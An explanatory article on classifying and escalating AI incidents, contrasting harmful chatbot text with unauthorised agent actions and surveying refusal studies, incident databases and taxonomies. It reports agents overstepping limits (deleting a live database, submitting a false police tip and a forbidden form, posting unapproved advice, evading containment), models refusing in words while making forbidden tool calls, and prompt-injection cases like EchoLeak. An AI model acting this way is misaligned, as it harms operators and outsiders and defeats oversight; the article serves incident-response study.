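# Classifying and Escalating AI Harms: Harmful Text and Unauthorised Agent Actions

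## Chatbots, agents and what counts as an incident

AI incident management means detecting, sorting, containing and reporting harm that AI systems cause. It draws on the older professions of online content moderation and computer security, and covers two kinds of event. The first is harmful text, such as false medical advice or encouragement to a person who is thinking of self-harm. The second is unauthorised action by a system that can operate other software, such as deleting files, spending money or logging in to a stranger's server. Organisations that run AI systems have to tell these apart early because content moderators usually cannot revoke a password, and the security engineers who can have rarely had to judge a conversation.

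### One request through two systems

Suppose a customer tells a shop that her kettle arrived broken, and a support employee types "refund this customer" into an AI system.

If that system is a chatbot, its language model takes in the conversation, including the employee's latest message, and returns text. It might draft an apology and recommend a refund of $40. This is conversational output, meaning text, images or speech that a system returns to a person, who must act on it before anything else happens. The employee reads the draft, looks up the order, and either issues the refund through the payment system or decides against it. If the model had written $400 by mistake, no money would be refunded until somebody acted on the draft.

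An AI agent can carry the same request through to the end. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes agents as systems that accomplish tasks "by autonomously interacting with the world". The model inside an agent may be the same one that runs the chatbot. The difference is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, passes it results and runs its requests (Ezell and colleagues call much of this "scaffolding"). At the shop, the harness first gives the model the employee's instruction and a list of tools for looking up an order, issuing a refund and sending an email, each with a short description. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names the order-lookup tool and fills in the customer's number. The harness passes this to the shop's database through an API, an interface by which one program makes requests of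 another, and returns the customer's record to the model. The model then makes a second tool call, giving the refund tool, the order number and the amount. The harness runs that too, the payment company moves the money, and the customer's account changes. The employee may find out only afterwards, from a message that the job is done.

The model has still only written text, but a program acts on that text. If the amount field holds 400 instead of 40, the shop loses $360 before anyone has looked. The fault can also lie outside the model. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history. When the database limits the number of requests, the lookup fails and the agent falls back on generic advice. If that agent also had a refund tool, the same missing record could lead to a wrong payment.

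In the agent's case, the employee still gives the instruction at the start. She may get another say later if whoever set up the agent configured the harness to hold certain calls until a person approves them, but people lose track of such settings. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that in September 2026 Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard belonging to Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, and sent the buyer his pickup address. Robb had expected Muse to ask him about offers, and later realised that he had set the permission to "Always". Meta maintained that the agent had not breached its privacy controls, and promised a clearer prompt. Robb had in effect approved a whole class of future actions at once, so no person reviewed the agent's reply before it went to the buyer.

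### Who answers for the agent, and how far its task reaches

An agent usually involves three parties: the developer, which builds the model; the deployer, which puts it into a product or workflow; and the operator, which runs and instructs a given agent. For the refund, the developer might be an AI laboratory, the deployer a company that sells support-desk software, and the operator the shop. One organisation can fill all three roles, as a laboratory does when it tests its own model. When the roles are split, each party knows only part of what went wrong. The shop knows what its employee asked for, the software company can see which tools the agent had, and only the laboratory knows what changed in the model last month. Ezell and colleagues point out that the people who report an incident often lack the system information and the model's written-out reasoning, which developers and deployers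 hold.

Task scope is the set of actions that the operator has authorised an agent to take for a task, whether explicitly or by implication. If an employee tells an agent to "refund this customer", the instruction clearly covers reading her order and returning what she paid, but not closing her account or browsing other customers' records, even though the employee didn't rule these out. Much of any task's scope is left unstated. A human colleague fills the gaps using common sense and office custom, but with an agent, people may have to argue afterwards about what the instruction implied.

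### Harm, broken rules and near-misses

Definitions of an incident differ over whether anyone has to suffer harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, requires it. Its definition, which Ezell and colleagues adopt as a starting point, covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of these harms:

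- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters most for chatbots, because a chatbot's text leads to injury only when a person acts on it. The OECD uses the term "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Wei and Heim define incidents more broadly in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, including all events that "did or could have caused harm".

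Computer security has long worked with a different test, under which a broken rule is enough. US federal law counts a violation of security policy or acceptable-use policy as an incident whether or not damage follows. The same idea runs through guidance on AI agents that three US agencies issued in October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They use the term "control incident" for an agent's significant uninstructed breach of its task scope or of human oversight, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. (The guidance writes "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI; this is the Trump administration's official term.)

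Counting only harm would miss an agent that breaks a rule by opening ten thousand customer files while issuing a correct refund, and counting only broken rules would miss a chatbot that talks a user into self-harm if no rule forbids it. A definition that covers both kinds of system therefore needs both tests. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a rule set by its operator or the law. A near-miss, in wording close to the agencies' own, is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

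On this definition, the agent that pays $400 has caused an incident, and so has the agent that pays the correct $40 but reads other customers' files. If the chatbot drafts a $400 refund and the employee catches it, the shop has had a near-miss. A shop that tracked only its losses would record only the $400 payment. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation and healthcare collect near-misses as well as accidents, and that investigators use both to find root causes.

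Counts of AI incidents therefore depend heavily on who is counting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses another measure. According to Mint, its database had as many as 44 entries by May 2026 in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intent. That number is not comparable to a count of injuries or data breaches.

### Two professions and what each expects to find

Trust and safety teams at online platforms judge what users post and decide which users may stay. User complaints and automatic classifiers (programs that score a text for threats or sexual material, for example) flag items for a reviewer, who compares each one with a written content policy. The team can then remove the item, label it or suspend the account behind it. AI companies adopted much of this for their chatbots, with usage policies, classifiers that check prompts and replies, and bans for accounts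 that break the rules.

Trust-and-safety teams expect to find a harmful message, a reader it might hurt and an author they can sanction, but a chatbot is hard to treat as that kind of author. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. Suspending a user would have achieved nothing. Volume is also a problem. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* warns that a gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before any reviewer sees one. Still, the harm in such cases lies in the words, so a reviewer with the transcript has most of what she needs to judge it.

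Security incident response developed to deal with break-ins. Its main US reference is NIST's Special Publication 800-61, which private companies follow voluntarily. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the publication from a 1991 forerunner through the first edition of 2004 to the current third revision, SP 800-61r3, of April 2025. That revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. A cybersecurity incident is more narrowly defined as an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information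 or an information system, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate law or security policy. Telling whether an adverse event is an incident usually requires analysis.

The previous edition (2012) presented incident response as a cycle. A team prepared, detected and analysed an incident, contained it and recovered, then held a review to inform its next preparations. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and most were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams should share lessons as soon as they learn them. The current edition therefore divides the work into six functions, which the shop could apply to its refund agent roughly as follows.

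| Function | What it covers | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, expectations and policy for cybersecurity risk | Decide who may switch the agent off |
| Identify | Understanding of current risks | List every system the agent can reach |
| Protect | Safeguards | Cap the refund it can issue |
| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks and compromises | Notice forty refunds in a minute |
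| Respond | Action on a detected incident | Halt the agent and revoke its credentials |
| Recover | Restoration of assets and operations | Correct the accounts, then restart |

Govern, Identify and Protect are ongoing and make up the preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself. Specialists share the work with others. Incident handlers verify what happened and limit the damage, while senior leaders may have to decide whether to shut down a critical service. Lawyers, press officers and the owners of the affected systems also take part.

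Nelson and colleagues illustrate the term "incident" with seven examples, including ransomware, phishing and stolen administrator credentials, all of which involve an attacker. People train on these examples, so security teams expect an attacker and a target. The legal definition is broader. It covers violations of security policy, which can happen without an attacker, so an agent that exceeds its permissions could well qualify.

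Some agent incidents suit this training well. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that caused the assistant to give away confidential data. Outside researchers reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. Security specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection, and it involves an attacker, a victim and a vulnerability to patch. Ezell and colleagues also mention an incident with no attacker, in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes to the system and left the machine unusable. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides, distinguish the two kinds grammatically, with AI as the object in a cybersecurity incident and the subject in what they call an AI-induced incident.

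Security teams also tend to assume that software failures can be reproduced. In the traditional routine Microsoft describes, a defect maps to a line of code and engineers verify a patch by replaying the failure. This routine is of limited use when a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) likewise finds that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe.

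Suppose the shop's agent sends refunds to the wrong customers all afternoon, using its own valid credentials. The trust-and-safety team receives no complaint about a message, because the messages are polite and accurate about what the agent did. The security team's monitoring shows an authorised account making well-formed requests. Each team could reasonably conclude that the matter is someone else's responsibility. NIST has recognised the problem and plans to revise SP 800-61. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions.

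### Why the question became pressing in 2026

At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon treated it as an open question whether existing guidance was sufficient. Over the next four months OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their agents had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during research or security tests. OpenAI's disclosure, in July, concerned a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face; Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* dates Anthropic's to 30 July, Meta's to 5 August and Google's to 18 September. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to contain them, whereas the other companies blamed misconfigured test environments that had been left connected to the internet. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion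 piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised agent actions from July to October, about half of which reached an outside party. He believes the true number is above 80, though that is his own tally and his company works in the field. In September an OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro, for its article *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, that the AI community had no clear standard yet for reporting misaligned behaviour across training, evaluation and deployment. The US agencies' guidance followed on 16 October. It is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate such agents, so a shop with a refund agent has to work out for itself how much of it applies.

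## Where the line between text and action holds and where it fails

The case for treating text and action differently rests on four questions: whether a person has to act before any harm occurs, whether anyone can undo the effect, how fast it spreads, and whose authority the system uses. For the shop's chatbot and its refund agent, all four answers support the distinction, so the example makes the line look clearer than it is.

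### What separates a sentence from a refund

An employee who has to act on a chatbot's draft has a chance to catch mistakes first, though someone who approves fifty drafts a day may stop reading them closely. An agent often acts without any such review.

Reversibility is a second reason to distinguish text from action. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, argue that people can filter or ignore harmful text, whereas a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, includes an example from July 2025, when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a change freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. But many actions, such as adding a calendar entry or labelling an email, are easy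 to reverse, and advice can't be taken back once someone has followed it.

Speed distinguishes harmful text from agent actions less well than people tend to assume. An agent can send forty refunds in a minute, and a popular chatbot can give thousands of people the same wrong answer in an afternoon. However, someone has to act on a wrong answer before it causes harm, so a company that notices in time can correct it or warn the people who received it.

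The last difference is authority. When the agent calls the refund tool, the payment company sees the shop's credentials and treats the request as the shop's own. A chatbot's reply normally doesn't open accounts or move money. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan of the security company NyxLab says AI security is increasingly about what authority agents have and which actions need approval. Authority is probably the most useful of the four for sorting incidents, because a team can usually identify it from the logs before anyone knows how much harm followed. It also affects how the team can respond, since an engineer can revoke a password but has no equivalent way to undo a sentence that a customer has read.

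### Refusing in chat, acting with tools

Another argument for the distinction comes from how models behave. AI developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and much of the testing measures refusals in text. If those refusals carried over to tool use, a shop could rely on tests of its model's text to judge whether to trust the model's actions.

Later researchers have used requests from *AgentHarm* (2024), an early benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested these requests on eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It presented the same requests in three settings. In the first, a plain chat, the model had no tools and had to answer in prose. In the second, the model was shown tools that would carry out the harmful task but was still told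 to answer in prose. In the third, it had the tools and was told to use them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Chat only | Tools visible, prose answer | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
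| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

All eight models refused less often when they had tools. In chat, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of requests and Gemma-4-12B refused 93.5%. With tools, Llama refused one request in ten and Gemma refused nearly eight in ten. A buyer who had only the chat results would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

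Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' internal activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when the models had tools, but a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused it. Tools therefore don't seem to cause the drop by hiding the harm from the model. The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain because the researchers scored the tool runs by looking for the forbidden function call but had another model judge the chat replies, and the wording of the two versions inevitably differed. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the figures may not hold for models that work through a problem before acting.

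Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, asked how many of the requests that a model refuses in chat lead to an unsafe tool call once it has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request came in a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a call was unsafe, for instance because it left out a required authorisation or asked for protected data. The five models were again open-weight.

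In chat, the models refused between 44% (Mistral-7B) and 76% (Llama-3.1-70B) of the harmful requests. With tools and no added pressure, between 10% and 52% of those refused requests led to an unsafe call. Qwen3-14B, which had refused 75% in chat, did worst. Command R 7B did best, but mainly because it made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. A safety reminder in the system prompt helped some models more than others, cutting Gemma 3's figure from 25% to 3% and Qwen3's from 63% to 39%. Like Rodríguez and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues could not hold the wording constant, since their tool prompts named the tools and their chat prompts didn't. They say they can't attribute the whole gap to the tools.

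Both experiments used fairly small models. Evidence on larger ones is more mixed. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models from different developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on attempts to obtain or misuse data in six regulated fields. They measured how often a model refused in words but attempted the forbidden call in the same run. The study had no separate chat condition, although later papers cite it as a comparison of chat with tool use. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 gave 266 clean refusals in text but attempted the forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79%). Claude's rate was 7%. When the prompt gave a safety reminder instead, rates across the six models ranged from 1% to 31%.

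Some of these runs are less bad than they sound. The model may have fetched the data, recognised what it was and declined to pass it on. In a real deployment, however, the query would already have gone to the database. A moderator who reviews incidents by reading transcripts will reasonably close the ticket after seeing "I must follow data protection protocols" at the end of a conversation, even though the query was sent.

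In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours when people rewrote the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no violations in chat and violation rates of up to 85% with tools.

More recent proprietary models do better, partly because they leave more tasks unfinished. *SEAM* (2026) gave computer-use agents (agents that operate a screen as a person would) tasks whose harm became apparent only from what was on the screen, and harmless versions of the same tasks. Five proprietary configurations carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of runs, compared with 17.5% to 91.6% for the other models. But Claude Opus 5 also stopped on roughly a quarter to a third of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort ran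 out of steps in 93% of the harmful runs, so its score of 0.2% reflects unfinished work more than refusal.

A good record on obvious misuse also doesn't guarantee a good record on subtler kinds. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports that most of the commercial phone agents it tested reacted to openly malicious tasks, such as threats, but rarely to tasks whose harm was hidden behind an ordinary-looking action. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's own tests found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more susceptible to harmful misuse in certain computer-use settings, including knowingly helping in small ways with work on chemical weapons.

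So far the evidence favours treating actions separately, at least when testing, but one experiment complicates this. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, studied eleven models that accept images as well as text, five of them proprietary. The models' tools could only zoom in on a picture, label its contents, read any text in it or run code on it, so the harm lay entirely in the final written answer. In one example, a user sent a photograph of a pickpocket and asked how to do the same. The rate at which models failed to refuse was higher with the tools for all eleven, by 5.7 percentage points on average. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo.

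Takehi and colleagues then replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. Refusals failed 34.2% of the time with the fake tool and 34.0% with the real one, so what the tool returned hardly mattered. Failures rose with the number of tool calls, and repeating the user's original request just before the final answer reduced them. One explanation is that the request gets lost among the tool results.

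The middle column of the table above also supports this, since those models refused less often while still instructed to answer in prose. If this holds generally, giving a model tools changes its behaviour, whether or not it uses them to do harm. A shop that adds a refund tool to its chatbot would therefore need to retest what the chatbot says, as well as test what it does.

All of this concerns requests or tasks that are harmful in themselves, but many agent incidents begin with an innocent one. Kumar and colleagues' catalogue includes 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered. We can learn little about those failures from a model's refusal rate, because the model had nothing to refuse.

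### A police tip, a forum post and an airline fare

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The agent filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders, though it had none. Anthropic described the submission on 9 October in "Investigating unintended model actions". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police learned of it from the company that week. They found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

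The tip was an action, even though it looks like a chatbot's false statement by the first of the four questions. It consisted entirely of words, and it could have sent an investigation the wrong way only if a detective acted on it. But the agent sent it to a police force that did not know it was dealing with a machine, whereas a chatbot would have shown it to the Anthropic employee running the test, who could have deleted it. Classification therefore depends less on a text's content than on who receives it and whether the operator meant them to.

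It is harder to say whether the agent exceeded its instructions. Its task was to carry out example tasks on web pages, and the only task a tip form offers is submitting a tip. Most people would say that permission to try things out on a website doesn't include lying to the police, but that judgment relies on an implied limit to the task. In the same post, Anthropic disclosed a clearer breach, in which an agent submitted a form to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, writes that the agent had explicit instructions not to submit the form, so identifying this breach doesn't depend on what the operator implied.

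An incident at Meta involved both an unauthorised action and harmful text. An internal agent posted technical advice to staff without approval. Employees who followed the advice exposed data, and Meta classed the event as "Sev 1", one of the highest grades on its internal scale. The unauthorised posting did no harm by itself, but people acted on incorrect advice, which is also how chatbots cause harm.

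This incident involved two faults, the error in the advice and the agent's publishing it without asking. An investigator who treats it only as an agent incident will tighten the agent's permission to post. That would be sensible, but a person asked to approve the post might well have approved it, since the staff who read the advice didn't spot the error either. If the investigator treats it only as bad output, they will try to improve the advice but leave the agent able to publish without asking.

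This difficulty is common. Kumar and colleagues assign each event in their catalogue exactly one of four roles, including "agent acted" and "human acted on output". They flagged the role as debatable in 113 of the 487 records, nearly a quarter. They also had a written codebook and time to think, which a duty engineer handling an incident at night does not have.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) suggests that a chatbot's text can carry authority. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online. The airline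 argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal found this argument remarkable and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

The tribunal compensated a customer who had reasonably relied on a careless statement; it did not enforce the chatbot's offer as a contract. Its decisions also don't bind other courts. For the airline, though, the practical effect was much the same as if the chatbot had been able to grant discounts. The chatbot made no tool call and used no credential, but its statement still cost the airline money because it spoke to customers in the company's name.

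The refund example needs correcting, because the effect of the chatbot's words depends on who reads them. If the shop's chatbot drafts "we'll refund you $400" for an employee, she can fix the amount, but if it sends those words directly to the customer, the shop may owe something as soon as the customer relies on them.

### Fatal words and trivial actions

A more basic objection is that the line between text and action doesn't measure how serious a harm is, which matters most. Text alone can contribute to a death, as bereaved families have alleged in lawsuits against chatbot companies. An agent that opens one customer record too many has acted without authority but probably harmed nobody. An organisation that ranked every unauthorised action above all harmful text would investigate that record before responding to a suicidal user.

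In the catalogue of Kumar and colleagues, 31 of the 36 events (86%) in which a person acted on an AI system's output involved actual harm, compared with 124 of the 380 (33%) in which the agent itself acted. This gap does not show that text is more dangerous than action, so it supports the objection less than it first seems to. Security researchers publish flaws in agents before anyone exploits them, and these disclosures make up much of the catalogue, whereas people rarely report bad advice that nobody followed. Kumar and colleagues warn that their figures describe what people disclosed and can't serve as rates of harm, and they left out ordinary text-only jailbreaks. The 31 cases do show that having a person between the text and the harm does not guarantee safety.

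Defenders of the distinction can answer by using it only to decide who responds to an event and how. Severity would be judged separately, based on what happened or nearly happened. The suicidal user's case would then go, with the highest priority, to people who know how to handle such a conversation, while the extra customer record would go to an engineer and could wait until Monday.

One good practical reason to divide the work this way is that the two kinds of event leave different evidence. The transcript is often enough to assess a harmful reply. *AgentHazard* (2026) argues that the main danger with agents is often a series of steps that each look acceptable and become harmful only in combination. Somebody therefore has to reconstruct the whole sequence from logs. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that models used as monitors had significantly more trouble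 spotting unsafe computer actions than unsafe chatbot replies. Although a conversation can also turn harmful gradually over weeks, reviewing text and reviewing actions require different skills.

The answer works well for the police tip. Engineers can stop the agent and find out what else it submitted, and someone can call the Philadelphia police. But classifying the tip as an action isn't enough to determine how serious it was. The police had received a false statement about a murder, but no investigator had seen it, so it did little damage, though it could have done much more.

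The distinction between text and action works less well for the other two cases. *Moffatt* involved only text, so it would go to content reviewers, who would find a polite, relevant reply that broke no content policy. A lawyer and whoever owned the fare rules could have helped. At Meta, security staff had to close off the exposed data, the agent's owners had to deal with its permission to post, and somebody had to correct the advice before another colleague followed it. Closing the case once one team had finished would have left part of the problem in place. Responders can use the distinction to decide whom to call first, but they can't rely on it to identify everyone they need.

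The seriousness of a harm depends partly on whether it came from text or an action, because the features that set actions apart, such as speed, irreversibility and borrowed authority, also affect how bad things could get. An agent that has opened one record it shouldn't have may open ten thousand in the next few minutes with the same credentials. That is a reason to halt it at once, even if the first record turns out not to matter. An organisation that confuses urgency with seriousness will either overrate small breaches or respond to them too slowly. The distinction also applies to conversations, since a user who may be in danger tonight needs a quick response before anyone has settled what part the chatbot played.

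The line between text and action is weakest when an organisation uses it to assign events to teams that each grade seriousness by their own measure. Security teams usually look at the systems and data affected, so they would give a conversation that encourages self-harm the lowest rating, since every system worked and no data leaked. Content teams may overlook the action in a false police tip and see only one untrue sentence among the many that chatbots produce every day. An event's rating then depends on which team receives it. To prevent that, an organisation needs either one scale that both teams use or somebody outside both who assigns the rating.

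## Sorting incidents by cause, event and who directed the action

Two teams can rate an incident on the same scale only if they first describe it the same way. Often one person logs a "prompt injection", another an "unauthorised payment" and a third a "customer loss", and all three mean the same incident. Banks faced this problem before they had AI agents. Their risk managers record the cause, the observable event, and the impact on the business or its customers in separate columns. Politano's *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (2026) applies this scheme to agents. Prompt injection and misconfiguration are causes, an unauthorised payment or a data leak is an event, and a financial loss or an injury is an impact.

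### One refund, five entries

Suppose an attacker poses as a customer and emails the shop with hidden instructions. The shop's agent reads the email and refunds $400 to the attacker's card. Its confirmation message also gives the attacker another customer's home address. The agent could refund that much because an engineer had removed the cap on refunds a week earlier.

If the shop keeps a single list of AI risks, staff could reasonably tick "prompt injection", "missing refund cap", "unauthorised payment", "data leak" and "financial loss" for one incident. The monthly report then shows five incidents and, if each entry includes the $400, a loss of $2,000. With three columns, staff enter two causes, a payment and a $400 loss on one row, and the report shows one incident.

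Politano lets an incident have several causes and wants firms to record every material impact. Each incident gets only one primary event, so that the event counts add up to the number of incidents. Separating the columns also helps the shop choose fixes. Better email filtering might stop this attacker, while a cap on refunds limits the loss from any wrong payment, including one a confused agent makes without an attacker.

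Staff can record only one event per incident, so if they choose the payment, a colleague who later searches the log for data leaks will miss the exposed address. The shop could instead give each incident a number, list the leak as a secondary event, and count incidents by number.

A bigger difficulty is that two of Politano's event categories differ only in their cause. The event is "unauthorized execution" if an attacker has redirected the agent, and "autonomous policy violation" if the agent exceeds its limits without outside manipulation. Staff would have to finish investigating before they could classify the event. It seems simpler to log the event as an unauthorised payment in both cases and record separately who directed it.

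### General incident databases

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, calls the AI Incident Database the most comprehensive collection of AI incidents so far. The nonprofit project has collected more than 1,200 incidents, mostly from news reports, since it launched in November 2020. Outside groups do much of the sorting. The database's *List of taxonomies* has three classification schemes.

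The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, contributed a taxonomy that classifies harms and the sectors in which they occur. Its annotators look for a "chain of harm", the series of events leading from a system's deployment to the damage, and count the damage as an AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to it. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers causes, recording what a system was for, what technology it used and how that technology failed.

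Public reports limit how precisely anyone can identify a cause. Ezell and colleagues mention a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, which the database attributes to "distributional bias". Readers can't tell from that label whether, for instance, the company had given poor instructions to the people who rated the model's answers during training. Coverage is also incomplete. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), only 214 incidents had CSET's labels at the time.

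Hoffmann, of CSET, used the database to derive six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because of where it is used. Her example of integration harm is Starbucks' scheduling software, which matched shifts to predicted store traffic and left staff with hours that changed at short notice.

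In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures. The totals for the six mechanisms exceed 200 because one incident can involve several. In 48 cases she couldn't tell misuse from harmful design because outsiders couldn't see which system was involved. Her categories are also broad. "AI failure" would cover both a biased sentencing score and a coding agent that deletes a database, so an engineer could do little with the label alone.

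The third scheme is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify incidents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents. For each one, the model assigns a risk domain, rates the harm and records, among other things, whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The causal fields come close to recording who directed an action, but a cheating customer and an outside hacker would probably both be recorded as a human acting intentionally.

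MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how the tracker's staff tested this method on ten incidents. Two people classified the incidents separately and then agreed on final labels, which the staff compared with the labels from eight models. On the causal fields, every model agreed with the final labels more than the two people had initially agreed with each other. Ten incidents are too few to establish much, and the project has yet to complete a systematic validation. The staff also made the models choose a single label within each taxonomy. They suggest scoring the relevance of every label in future, which would help with incidents like the $400 refund, where a payment and a leak happened together.

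The OECD's monitor draws on clusters of news articles and covers hazards as well as incidents. In a comparison of these resources, Kumar and colleagues note that the monitor records the type and severity of harm, the people affected and the place. None of the general databases consistently requires an editor to record what tools an agent had, how independently it acted, or what prompted it to act.

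They also contain relatively little about agents. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*. This may reflect journalists' interests more than where harm occurs, since Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents whatever attracts attention. A shop could use these collections to learn what kinds of AI harm reach the news, but they would do little to help it decide which permission to remove from its refund agent.

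### Registries and frameworks for agents

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to supply the missing detail. They searched 17 kinds of source, from vulnerability advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left the 487 records. Each has a working link and a verbatim quotation that supports it; the researchers set aside another 52 leads that lacked such support. Besides the agent's role, the main fields cover:

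- how the event became public: as an attack in the wild, a safety failure without an adversary, a vulnerability that somebody reported responsibly, or a research demonstration;
- whether a real party suffered a consequence;
- how independently the system acted, on a four-step range from assistant to fully autonomous;
- which of twelve kinds of system it involved, such as a browser agent or a coding agent;
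- what triggered it, for example a hidden instruction, a malicious component or a conventional software flaw;
- which safeguards the source mentions.

These fields distinguish a proven weakness from actual damage. EchoLeak, a flaw that let a crafted email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, counts as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. The Replit agent's deletion of a live database counts as realised harm.

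Kumar and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of harm, partly because the share of harmful records depends largely on how events become public. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and safety failures, but in only five of the other 285, which are responsible disclosures and research demonstrations.

The same caution applies to autonomy. Among records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 8% of those for assistants involved harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may well matter, but this comparison can't show that it does, because 76 of the 83 assistant records came from vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which seldom involve a victim, compared with 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents.

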